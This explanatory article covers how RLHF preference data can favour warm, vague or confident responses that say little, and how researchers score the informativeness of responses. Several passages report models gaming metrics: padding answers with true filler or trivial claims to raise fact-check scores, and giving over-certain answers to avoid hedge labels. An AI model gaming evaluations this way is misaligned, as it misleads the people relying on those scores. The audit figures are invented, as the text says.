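# Content-free but highly rated responses in human preference data

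## How preference data are made, and what counts as a content-free response

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude first learn to predict text, and later learn which of their possible responses people prefer. For the later stage, developers show a person two responses to the same prompt and record which one the person picks. Training a model on these picks is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF contributed a lot to the success of the first ChatGPT, but a person may pick a response because it is kind, fluent or confident, even though it contains almost nothing they could use. A model trained on enough of these picks will probably write more responses like that. To find out whether preference data contain many such picks, we need to know something about how the data are made, and we need a definition of "almost nothing" that works on real responses.

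### From two responses to a trained model

OpenAI established the usual method with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3, which could continue a text but was poor at following instructions, on example responses that people had written. Their models then wrote several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. About 40 contractors, the raters, ranked these responses from best to worst, four to nine at a time. Every two responses in a ranking form a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, the two responses and a label that records which one the rater preferred. Ranking four responses produces six pairs and ranking nine produces 36, so the raters could produce many pairs quickly.

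Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes raters who include paid workers following detailed instructions, ChatGPT users who see two responses side by side, and visitors to Arena, a public site for comparing anonymous models. Some interfaces also record how strong the preference is. Anthropic's early interface used an eight-point scale, but the company reduced each rating to a binary choice before training on it. Developers now use AI models as raters too, although Lambert says the leading companies still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

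No rater could read every response that a model writes during training, so developers build a stand-in. A reward model is a language model that they have altered to take in a prompt and a response and put out a single number, the score. The link between scores and picks is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

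$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two responses have scores of 2 and 1, the probability that the first is chosen is $e^2 / (e^2 + e^1)$, or about 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), which is 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal and about 95% when the first is three points higher.

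Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the raters' choices probable. For each preference pair, the training program computes a loss, $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability that the formula gave to the response the rater chose. The only information this calculation uses from the rater is which response they chose. The loss is 0.31 if they chose the response with the score of 2, and 1.31 if they chose the other one. The program then adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss, which raises the chosen response's score relative to the other's. The adjustment is largest when the formula gave the chosen response a low probability.

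In the last step the chat model writes responses to another batch of prompts, about 31,000 for InstructGPT, and the reward model scores them without any human labels. A reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. On average it maximises

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi$ the probability that the chat model now gives to that response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability it gave before this step began. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Without the penalty, the chat model could wander off into kinds of text on which the reward model's scores mean very little.

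Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to skip the separate reward model. For the chat model that best solves the problem above, the score of a response equals $\beta \log(\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a preference pair share a prompt, so that term drops out of the gap $r_A - r_B$. Developers can therefore put the chat model's probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the model directly on the preference pairs. This is simpler and takes less computing, but it uses the same labels, so any preference for empty responses in them remains.

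Preference training is now one of several stages in training a model. For mathematics and code, developers can reward a model when a program confirms that its answer is correct. Preferences matter most where no such check exists, including for many of the questions people ask about their own lives.

### One question, four responses

Suppose a tenant writes: "I moved out of my apartment in California six weeks ago and my landlord still has my deposit. How do I get it back?" Here are four responses a chat model might give.

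- Warm and empty: "I'm so sorry you're going through this. It's completely understandable that you feel frustrated, and you deserve fair treatment. Reaching out shows how seriously you take this, and I'm sure you'll find a way through."
- Broad and vague: "There are several ways to approach a deposit dispute. Tenants have certain rights, and good communication and documentation can make a real difference. Depending on your situation, you may also want to explore other options."
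- Confident and empty: "You can absolutely win this. The key is to take control: be firm, know your rights and don't back down. Tenants who follow a clear strategy get results."
- Specific: "California gives a landlord 21 days after you move out to return the deposit or send an itemised list of deductions, so yours is late. Write to the landlord today, cite Civil Code section 1950.5, state the amount and set a deadline of ten days. If the money doesn't come, file in small claims court, where you won't need a lawyer."

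A content-free response gives the asker almost nothing they could use or check, however fluent or kind it is. A specific response to a tenant, by contrast, lets them look up a statute and write a letter. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar idea, empty rhetoric, meaning fluent and superficially persuasive text that offers "no actionable or factual insight".

The warm response consists of validation, which means affirming a user's feelings, claims or choices. It affirms a frustration the tenant already knew about. The vague response makes broad statements where the question called for specific ones. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a taxonomy of slanted writing, describes phrasing so unspecific that it can "mean anything and nothing", and notes that such phrasing gives critics nothing definite to dispute. Readers also tend to fill the gaps with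 whatever meaning they would like. A tenant who wants to sue and a tenant who wants a quiet word with the landlord could both think the vague response supports them.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) give a similar example about the benefits of exercise: "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being." Every item is true, but a reader who already believed exercise is good for you learns very little. They suggest that raters may penalise such statements less because they contain less that could be proved false.

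The confident response is slightly hard to classify because it does make claims. Liang and colleagues might well count "Tenants who follow a clear strategy get results" as an unverified claim, which is another of their categories. But the response never names the strategy, and without the confident tone, its advice amounts to not giving up.

We can make "almost nothing" more exact by counting the possibilities a claim rules out. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) measures information in roughly this way, so "X is a person" carries none when everyone under discussion is a person. "Tenants have certain rights" gives this tenant about as little information, while "21 days" rules out every other deadline.

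People disagree about whether a response is empty. Liang and colleagues had ten participants judge whether each of 30 responses contained empty rhetoric. Their agreement was 0.18 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When at least 80% of the participants agreed, an AI judge (a language model instructed to classify responses) matched them every time. So some responses are clearly empty or clearly not, but people disagree about many in between, and any count of content-free responses depends a good deal on the threshold used.

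### What the term does not cover

A response can be false without being content-free. A fifth response might read, "California gives landlords 90 days, so wait another seven weeks before you do anything." This is wrong and could delay the tenant, but it has plenty of content, and the tenant can compare it with the statute and catch the mistake. What Liang and colleagues call paltering also has content. A salesman who praises a fund's strong past returns and leaves out its high risks has told the customer something true, and the harm comes from what the customer will conclude. Informativeness, as a measure of quality, counts only correct, relevant and specific information, so the 90-day response would score badly on it despite having content. A rater who checks facts has a fair chance of catching the false response, but the warm response contains no facts to check.

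Length is also a poor guide to whether a response is content-free. The specific response could run to two pages, with a draft of the letter, the steps for filing a claim and the penalty a court may add when a landlord has acted in bad faith, and every line might be useful. Under a sensible rating rubric in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), the judge marks a response as verbose only for repeating itself, and never for adding new and useful information, however much there is. *Not What, But How* (2026) audits responses against the philosopher Paul Grice's conversational maxims. Its standard is enough information to answer the question and no unnecessary detail. A bloated response fails that standard because it includes unnecessary detail, a content-free one fails because it gives too little information, and a long response that says nothing fails on both counts.

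Responses that say "I don't know" are harder to classify. Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, and in one version told the models to reply "I have no comment" when unsure. That reply counts as truthful but uninformative, which seems right, since the asker learns nothing from it. But an admission of ignorance can be informative. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a customer asks a shopping assistant which of three televisions has an OLED screen, and the product data list an LED panel for one and no panel type for the others. One response reports exactly that, while another says that the two unknown sets "could potentially deliver" superior picture quality. The first response tells the customer what the shop knows and what is left to find out.

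A warranted "I don't know" is not content-free, particularly when it includes what would settle the question. If the landlord has charged the tenant $300 for carpet stains, an honest response might be that nobody can predict the ruling without seeing the photographs and knowing the age of the carpet. Hedging about the 21-day deadline would not be warranted, because the deadline is in the statute. Ouyang and colleagues themselves listed "long hedging answers to simple questions" among InstructGPT's faults. A model that is unsure of the exact figure can say "within a few weeks", which rules out less than "21 days" but still tells a tenant who has waited six weeks that something is wrong.

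If the tenant had instead asked for comfort, writing, "I lost my deposit case today and I feel stupid. I don't want advice, I just need to tell someone," the warm response, or something close to it, would be what they asked for, and the specific response would be tone-deaf. Whether a response is content-free therefore depends on the prompt as well as the response. Warmth and content do not usually compete. Lambert gives two responses to a person who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt one tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The warm one, which if anything has the better advice, calls the panic a normal reaction, then suggests one quick practice run and choosing the one or two points that the audience most needs to remember.

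### Which response won, but not why

A rater who picks the warm response over the vague one may have liked the sympathy, disliked "depending on your situation", or thought neither response was any good and clicked the one on the left. The label is the same in each case. If the interface does not allow ties, a content-free response had to win, because both were content-free. Lambert notes more generally that a chosen response is only better than the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong. Empty responses among the chosen ones are therefore weak evidence that raters like emptiness. Pairs in which an empty response beat a specific one would be stronger evidence.

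Even those pairs are ambiguous. If the warm response beats the specific one, the rater may have preferred it because it was kinder, shorter or easier to read, or because it had no legal citation to worry about. The rater also probably has no deposit at stake. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their raters had not written the prompts and could misjudge what the real users wanted. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste among the qualities a reward model compresses into one score. That score rises whether a response wins on kindness or on substance.

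Raters may be answering different questions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Showing each rater the same pair twice would not reveal this, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "supportive" will answer consistently. It would be more likely to reveal what survey researchers call non-attitudes, the answers people give when they have no real opinion but feel they should have one.

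Some researchers try to recover the missing reason. Raters in *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) could explain their choices in an optional text box. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) describes prompting a language model to guess, from the two responses and the label, which feature the rater had in mind. The guess may be right, but it is still an inference about someone who left no explanation. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead have a language model rewrite a response so that one feature changes while the others stay roughly the same, and then ask people which version they prefer. For the tenant's question, that would mean adding a line of sympathy to the specific response without changing what it says about the deadline, the letter and the court.

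## Scoring how much a response says

A preference dataset can be too large for anyone to read in full, so finding the content-free responses requires a score that a program can compute. Researchers have built several such scores, mostly for other purposes, such as catching false claims or discouraging wordy answers. All of these scores are high for some responses that tell the asker very little.

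### Counting claims and checking them

The most developed method splits a response into small claims and checks each one against a source. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version, FActScore (2023), which broke biographies into statements that each held one piece of information. Its extraction method did not carry over to other subjects. TruthfulQA, the test on which "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative, instead gave each answer separate scores for truth and information. Amatya and colleagues, like many who use TruthfulQA today, grade its answers only as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a correct answer gets the same grade however much it says.

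VeriScore, a 2024 successor to FActScore, works on long responses about any subject. A language model picks out the claims that somebody could verify, using the surrounding sentences for context, and the program then checks each claim against ten web search results. If the response makes $T$ claims and the search results support $S$ of them, the scores are

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K}$$

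Precision, $P$, is the share of a response's claims that are supported. Recall, $R_K$, compares the number of supported claims with a target, $K$, which is usually the median number of claims in a pool of models' responses. A biography with 25 claims, 15 of them supported, has a precision of 0.60. With a target of 20, its recall is 0.75 and its combined score is 0.67.

Precision should be reported with recall because a response can be precise while saying almost nothing. Amatya and colleagues compared six models, including one whose training had pushed it towards one-word answers. That model averaged 0.6 claims per biography and had the highest precision of the six, but its recall was 0.019. The target $K$ is also a weak point, because the combined score for identical responses moved by more than 0.1 when the researchers changed the pool of models used to set it.

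Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where their labels agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. VeriScore rejects a true claim if its search finds no evidence for it, which probably explains some of the difference. So a response may score low because its claims are hard to verify rather than wrong.

The bigger problem for finding content-free responses is that VeriScore gives full credit to true claims unrelated to the question. "Sacramento is the capital of California" would count in favour of any response to the tenant. Amatya and colleagues found such filler in about two fifths of the long responses they scored. When they had a language model remove it, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general factual questions. These drops are upper limits because the model also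 removed many relevant claims. One training method they tested rewarded models for supported claims, and the reward rose as responses included more filler.

Repetition and truisms work as well as filler. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that a biography of Joe Biden could say "Biden is a human" ten times and have perfect precision. Models trained to write obvious or repetitive text easily reached a precision above 80% in their experiments. Their remedy is a filter that runs before the fact-checking and gives each claim $c$ a weight:

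$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid H)$$

$H$ is a list of statements that are true of nearly any subject, such as "X is a person" and "X exists", and a language model estimates how probable each claim is given those statements. A claim with a probability of 99% has a weight of 0.01, and one with a probability of 5% has a weight of 3.0. The filter then keeps the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim implies another. If a biography says that Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, also saying that he was a pilot adds no weight.

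This weighting should give little credit to "Tenants have certain rights", but it may still reward the claim about Sacramento, because a claim can be improbable and still be useless to the person asking. Jiang and colleagues therefore also describe multiplying the weight by a yes-or-no judgement of relevance.

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, start instead with the facts a good response should contain. Their program retrieves documents about the question, extracts facts from them and merges duplicates. An AI judge rates each fact from 1 to 5 on its relevance to the question and, separately, on how central it is to the topic. The program rescales both ratings to a 0 to 1 range and combines them into one measure of the fact's importance. The response's score is the total importance of the facts it covers, divided by the total importance of all the facts.

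Suppose the list for the tenant has three facts, with their importance in parentheses: the 21-day deadline (1), the option of small claims court (0.75), and the statute number (0.25). A response that mentions only the deadline covers a third of the facts but scores 1 / (1 + 0.75 + 0.25), or 50%. The Sacramento sentence now scores zero, as does "Tenants have certain rights".

However, a longer response has more chances to match a fact on the list. On one of the three sets of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about eight claims for every fact on the list. It had the highest recall of six models, 44%, and the lowest precision, 29%. The quality of the list also depends on the documents that the search finds, and there may not be any for a question about someone's own life.

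When no such list exists, a second response can serve as the reference. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave models ordinary questions with and without a trivial restriction, such as a ban on commas. GPT-4o listed 11 to 20 factual claims from each unrestricted response and checked which ones also appeared in the restricted version, and on average 49.8% did. When bullet points were banned, responses kept 89% of their length but only 58% of the claims, so a response can lose much of its content without getting much shorter.

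Preference pairs contain two responses to the same prompt, so an auditor could list the claims in the rejected response and count how many the chosen one also makes. But if the rejected response is padded, the list will include the padding, and a concise chosen response will score lower for leaving it out. It is probably worth also running the comparison the other way, listing the chosen response's claims and counting how many the rejected one makes.

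### Giving a correct decade less than a correct year

Claim counting treats "Einstein was born in the nineteenth century" and "Einstein was born on 14 March 1879" as one supported claim each. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, define a score that separates them. It takes an answer and the correct value, and first works out how far the answer narrows things down:

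$$G(\ell) = \frac{\log\left(\Omega_{\text{prior}} / \Omega(\ell)\right)}{\log\left(\Omega_{\text{prior}} / \Omega^{*}\right)}$$

Here $\ell$ is the level of detail, such as a year or a decade, and $\Omega(\ell)$ is the amount of uncertainty left at that level. $\Omega_{\text{prior}}$ is the uncertainty before any answer, which Ellinger and Groh set at 1,000 years for dates, and $\Omega^{*}$ is the uncertainty at the finest level, a single day. The utility of the answer is then

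$$U = \begin{cases} G(\ell) & \text{if the answer is correct at its own level of detail} \\ 0 & \text{if there is no answer} \\ -1 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

For dates, the denominator is always log(1,000 × 365), or 12.81 with natural logarithms. "The late 1870s" covers a third of a decade, about 3.33 years, so its utility is log(1,000 / 3.33) / 12.81 = 5.70 / 12.81, or 0.445. "The nineteenth century" covers 100 years, so its utility is 2.30 / 12.81, or 0.180. "The early 1880s" is as narrow as "the late 1870s" but wrong, so it gets −1.

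| Answer to "When was Einstein born?" | Years left open | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 1879 | 1/365 | 1.000 |
| 1879 | 1 | 0.539 |
| The late 1870s | 3.33 | 0.445 |
| The nineteenth century | 100 | 0.180 |
| I don't know | 1,000 | 0 |
| The early 1880s | wrong | −1 |
| 10 March 1879 | wrong | −1 |

Every tenfold narrowing adds 0.18 to the score. The penalty for a wrong answer makes a less specific answer worth giving, though it looks harsh in the last row, where the answer has the right month and year. Suppose a model is certain of the year and has a probability $p$ of being right about the day. Guessing the day has an expected utility of $p - (1 - p)$, which beats the 0.539 for the year only when $p$ is above 77%. Earlier scores of this kind gave 0 to both wrong answers and refusals. Under that rule, guessing the day has the higher expected score once $p$ passes 54%.

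Plain accuracy, by contrast, is easy to raise by being vague. Ellinger and Groh took birth and death dates given by a small model, LFM2.5-1.2B, and replaced every date more specific than a century with its century. Accuracy rose from 14% to 87%. Average utility rose from −0.74 to 0.03, barely better than refusing every question. The utility score seems a fairer measure of what the answers were worth.

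The utility score also has a weakness, because it always ranks a safe, broad answer above silence. A model that knows only that a person was Victorian can score 0.18 every time. Ellinger and Groh found the same problem with questions about authors, spouses, owners and record labels. They ranked correct answers above refusals and refusals above wrong answers, and used detail to decide between two correct answers. They then added a template answer, "[title] was written by an author", and counted it as correct. It won more often than it lost against every model they tested, including those they had trained to match an answer's detail to the model's confidence.

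The formula also needs a scale of levels from specific to vague. Dates and places have one. For places, a correct country scores 0.505 and a correct continent 0.181. The tenant's deadline could have one too, running from "21 days" to "a few weeks" to "a certain period", but there is no obvious scale from "write to the landlord today" to "explore other options".

For free text, Ellinger and Groh tried measures that need no ladder. Two people compared the detail in 200 pairs of answers, discussed their disagreements and settled on final labels. For the 162 pairs that could be put in order, the researchers measured how well each automatic method matched those labels, using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Granuscore, a program built to estimate how fine-grained a text is, reached 0.26. A word count reached 0.38, the two together 0.48, and an AI judge 0.57. Before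 their discussion, the two people had agreed with each other at 0.55 on the full set, so the AI judge did about as well as one could hope. The word count's score is weak evidence that length measures detail in general, because these were single-sentence answers to factual questions, where an extra word is often a name or a date.

### Density and excess length

Another family of measures divides content by length. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked 19 experts in writing, language technology and related fields what makes a text "slop", the popular word for low-quality AI writing. One feature the experts named was density, the amount of substance relative to length. The researchers matched it to two existing measures, token entropy and idea density.

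Token entropy measures how unpredictable each token (a word or part of a word) is, given the text before it. Stock phrases such as "it's completely understandable that you feel frustrated" are easy to predict and score low. But false statements can be harder to predict than true ones. "California gives a landlord 47 days" would probably score higher than the same sentence with the correct number, and a string of random words would score higher than either.

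Idea density is the number of propositions in a text (roughly its verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and conjunctions) divided by the number of words. "Good communication and documentation can make a real difference" has about four propositions in nine words, or 0.44. "California gives a landlord 21 days" has two in six words, or 0.33, if we count "21" as an adjective. The emptier sentence scores higher because idea density depends on grammar, regardless of how much an adjective like "good" or "real" rules out.

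Readers have some shared sense of density. Three professional copy-editors marked up news articles and short answers for Shaib and colleagues, and they agreed moderately well on which texts had low-density passages. Their agreement was 0.55 on a statistic that corrects for how often each label occurs, though Cohen's kappa was only 0.17. Programs did worse at reproducing the editors' overall verdicts. The best set of automatic features, which described sentence structure, rated a sloppy text as sloppier than a clean one only 64% to 68% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It still beat the metrics that the researchers had matched to the experts' own categories.

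A density score can also end up measuring only length. Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, measured density as keywords per 100 words, with a limit of 30 keywords per response. Nearly every response reached the limit, so a 200-word response scored about 15 and a 400-word response about 7.5, regardless of content. Across 1,348 responses, the rank correlation between density and length was almost exactly −1, so sorting by density was nearly the same as sorting from shortest to longest. Nguyen and colleagues reported this and told readers not to treat density as separate evidence. If raters in a preference dataset chose responses that scored low on such a measure, this would show only that they chose longer responses.

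Density can mislead even when measured well, because a short response can be dense and still leave out most of what the asker needed. In the experiment with banned commas and bullet points, Qwen-2.5-7B shortened its responses so much that they contained more claims per word than before, but they omitted 62% of the original claims.

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, measure surplus length directly. They wrote 304 prompts that need only a short reply, and for each one the shortest answer that would still be correct, clear and sufficient. If that answer is $B$ characters long and the model's response is $L$ characters long, then

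$$\text{YapScore} = \max(0,\; L - B)$$

A response's YapScore is the number of characters it has beyond the shortest sufficient answer. For "What is the capital of Australia?", the shortest sufficient answer is "Canberra", which has 8 characters. "The capital of Australia is Canberra." has 37, so its YapScore is 29. A model's overall score is the average of its median YapScores on three types of prompt: unclear messages such as "help", short factual questions, and requests for one line of code. The median YapScore varied by an order of magnitude across 76 models.

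YapScore deliberately ignores correctness, so answering "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital gets a perfect 0, as does a blank response. It also treats all surplus text alike, so explaining why the capital is not Sydney raises the score as much as pleasantries of the same length. This is reasonable for the prompts Borisov and colleagues chose, because they rewrote or removed any prompt on which reviewers kept disagreeing about the shortest sufficient answer. Few requests for advice would pass that review, because some tenants, for example, need only "send a written demand, then go to small claims court", while others need help writing the letter.

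### Asking an AI judge for a label

An AI judge needs no ladder, no list of facts and no shortest answer, only a description of what to look for. Liang and colleagues gave theirs, OpenAI's o3-mini, four descriptions:

- Empty rhetoric sounds persuasive but has no substance, as in "This red car combines style, charm, and adventure that captivates everyone."
- Weasel words sound informative but avoid any firm statement, as in "Studies suggest our product may help improve results in some cases."
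- Paltering misleads with true statements, like the salesman's pitch for the fund.
- Unverified claims state something confidently without evidence, such as a product feature that nobody has confirmed.

Weasel words overlap with vagueness, so they and empty rhetoric are the two labels that matter most for finding content-free responses.

Liang and colleagues found the low agreement between people on empty rhetoric when they tested this judge. They had 1,200 people assess 30 responses for all four faults and used the majority's answer as the reference, counting ties as yes. People agreed only slightly on each label, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, but the judge usually matched the majority.

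| Label | Agreement among people (alpha) | Judge matches the majority | Judge and majority (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 0.18 | 70% | 0.41 |
| Weasel words | 0.03 | 83% | 0.21 |
| Paltering | 0.11 | 70% | 0.39 |
| Unverified claims | 0.18 | 90% | 0.80 |

The 83% agreement for weasel words is less impressive than it looks, because the majority gave most responses the same answer, and a judge that always gave that answer would also have matched the majority often. Kappa is so low because it corrects for this. For empty rhetoric, 70% agreement means that the judge and the majority disagreed on nine of 30 responses. That may be good enough to compare two large groups of responses, provided that the judge errs about equally on both, but it is an unreliable basis for calling any single response empty.

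In a follow-up with 300 people, Liang and colleagues showed participants the judge's verdict and reasoning, then asked whether they agreed. Participants agreed 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the label. The researchers acknowledge that seeing the verdict first probably swayed people. The result shows that the judge's explanations are persuasive but not that they are correct, a distinction that is particularly important when the judge is assessing persuasive but empty text.

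The labels also mark whether a fault appears anywhere in a response. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a sales assistant praises a used car's vibrant colour but also tells the buyer about its engine misfires and past accidents. A judge could fairly mark this response for empty rhetoric, even though it gives the buyer the most important information about the car. To find content-free responses, the judge should identify what information a response contains apart from its rhetoric.

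The judge's instructions list "some", "many", "might" and "could" as warning signs of weasel words, so the judge may mislabel a warranted hedge. An honest response to the tenant with the stained carpet might say that a court could allow the $300 charge if the carpet was nearly new. That hedge is warranted, but "could" is on the list. A model could avoid the label by writing "the court will allow the charge", which is worse advice.

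AI judges have done badly in other tests. Shaib and colleagues gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini the same guide to slop that their copy-editors had used. The editors called about a third of the texts slop, while the models called only 3% to 8% slop, and agreement between editors and models was roughly what chance would produce (kappa near zero). The editors hardly agreed with one another on that overall verdict either, so the models may not have had a consistent standard to match. When the researchers asked GPT-5 about low density alone, it did well at identifying the articles with a problem but highlighted only 8% of the text that the editors had marked. Newer models may do better, but that will not settle what counts as slop.

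The measured loss in quality also depends on whether the judge sees the responses separately or side by side. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had an AI judge score full and cut-down responses one at a time, the average drop in quality was 3.5%. When the same judge saw the two side by side, the drop was 23%. A judge may not notice what is missing from a thin response without a fuller one to compare it with. Ten human evaluators confirmed the loss, marking the shortened responses down more for information than for readability. However, in side-by-side comparisons AI judges tend to favour the longer answer even when the two are about equally good, according to studies that Borisov and colleagues review.

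### Two scores for the tenant's question

The four responses to the tenant show how far two of these measures can disagree. Suppose we score each one by hand, first by counting its claims as VeriScore does, with a target of four, and then by judging whether it is empty rhetoric.

| Response | Supported claims | Combined claim score | Empty rhetoric? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and empty | 0 of 0 | 0 | Yes |
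| Broad and vague | 3 of 3 | 0.86 | Yes |
| Confident and empty | 0 of 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Specific | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | No |

The vague response makes three claims that any search would support: there are several ways to approach a deposit dispute, tenants have certain rights, and communication and documentation can help. Its precision is perfect and its recall is 0.75. Adding a true but irrelevant claim, such as that Sacramento is the capital of California, would bring its score level with the specific response's.

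The specific response also gets too little credit. Its four claims are the 21-day limit, the alternative of an itemised list, the statute that covers both, and that small claims court does not require a lawyer. The instructions "Write to the landlord today", "state the amount" and "set a deadline of ten days" are arguably the most useful part for a tenant who wants the money back, but a program that extracts verifiable claims will skip them because instructions are neither true nor false.

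The judge's label is therefore the better choice for advice, because it measures whether the response offers anything to act on. It works best if the judge sees both responses and has a list of the steps a good answer would include. It is the wrong choice for a factual question. If the tenant had asked only how long a landlord has to return a deposit, the judge would label both "90 days" and "21 days" as substantial, and only checking the claim would tell them apart. The granularity score would be the right choice for "within a few weeks", because it could score that answer below "21 days" and above no answer. If the tenant had asked only for sympathy, the warm response would score poorly in both columns of the table, so an auditor has to sort the prompts by what people asked for before scoring the answers.

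## Which features of a response predict that raters choose it

A basic audit scores the content of both responses in each preference pair, calculates how often raters chose the emptier one, adjusts for length, and lists the pairs that the emptier response won. Someone then reads a sample of those pairs. This is the most useful step, because an empty response can win for good reasons.

### A basic audit of 1,000 pairs

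Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 random pairs from a dataset. An AI judge reads the two responses in each pair side by side and labels each response empty or substantive. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Responses in the pair | Pairs | Pairs in which raters chose an empty response |
|---|---|---|
| Both substantive | 640 | 0 |
| Both empty | 60 | 60 |
| One of each | 300 | 72 |

Raters chose an empty response in 132 pairs, or 13%, but in 60 of those they had nothing better to choose. In the 300 pairs that offered a real choice, they chose the empty response 24% of the time.

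The auditor then splits those 300 pairs by length.

| Length of the empty response | Pairs | Empty response won | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over a fifth longer than its rival | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Within a fifth of its rival | 80 | 16 | 20% |
| Over a fifth shorter than its rival | 120 | 16 | 13% |

An empty response was three times as likely to win when it was clearly longer than the other response as when it was clearly shorter, so some raters may have mistaken length for substance. The middle row best shows the effect of emptiness alone, because neither response gains much from its length.

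Controlling for length can remove a sign of quality along with a bias, because specific advice usually takes more words than vague advice. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) also note that longer answers may be more complete in *What Wins a Vote?*, their study of 137,293 votes on Compar:IA, a French government site that works much like Arena. They fitted their statistical model with and without length, and an auditor should probably report both figures too.

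There are only 72 pairs left to explain, so the auditor can read them all.

| What the auditor finds | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The fuller response was wrong | 20 |
| The user wanted comfort or small talk | 14 |
| The judge mislabelled a useful response as empty | 12 |
| The fuller response answered a different question | 8 |
| No good reason | 18 |

A rater who knows the law and has to choose between the warm response and the one that says landlords have 90 days should pick the warm one. It doesn't help the tenant, but it won't lead them to wait another seven weeks. The tenant who has just lost in court and wants to tell someone belongs in the second row. The third row includes warranted admissions of ignorance, such as the answer about the carpet stains, and clarifying questions that the user needed to answer before anyone could help. In the fourth row, the fuller response might explain how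 to recover a deposit from a car rental company.

That leaves 18 pairs, which is 6% of the 300 that offered a real choice and under 2% of the whole sample. Even in these pairs, raters may not have preferred the empty response. If they had clicked at random on one pair in ten, they would have chosen it in about 15 of the 300 by chance. Random clicks add noise to the labels but favour neither kind of response.

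The auditor should also read some of the 228 pairs that the substantive response won. Reading only the 72 pairs that the emptier response won can only make the problem look smaller, because it can reveal responses that the judge wrongly labelled as empty but not padded ones wrongly labelled as substantive. Only 18 of the 72 pairs look like mistakes, but a reward model trained on this dataset is trained on all 72 as wins for the emptier response, because the labels don't include reasons.

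### Finding differences that nobody thought to score

A basic audit can only find differences the auditor chose to measure. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first identifies how the responses in a dataset differ and then tests which differences predict the labels.

The method first turns each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then subtracts one response's list from the other's. The resulting list contains a good deal of information about how the two responses differ, but a reader can't interpret any single number in it.

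To make the 1,536 numbers readable, Movva and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that reconstructs them from 32 features, of which only about four are active for a typical pair. Because so few are available, each feature tends to represent a difference that recurs across many pairs, such as one response refusing a request and the other complying. A feature's value is positive if response A has more of it, negative if response B does, and zero if it is inactive.

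To name each feature, the researchers show GPT-5 five pairs in which the feature is especially strong and ask what distinguishes the responses. They repeat this with other examples until they have five candidate descriptions. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, then reads 300 new pairs and picks the response that fits each description better. The researchers keep the description that best matches the feature's actual values, and they drop the feature if even that one fails a significance test. Depending on the dataset, 16 to 31 of the 32 features passed.

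The raters' choices come in only at the last step, a logistic regression for each feature:

$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The coefficient $\beta_j$ measures how well feature $j$ predicts the choice after controlling for length. Splitting the 300 invented pairs into three rows was a cruder way to control for length.

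Movva and colleagues convert each coefficient into a win-rate change. A change of −14 points means that, of two equally long responses, the one with more of the feature is 14 points less likely to win than the other, for instance 43% against 57%.

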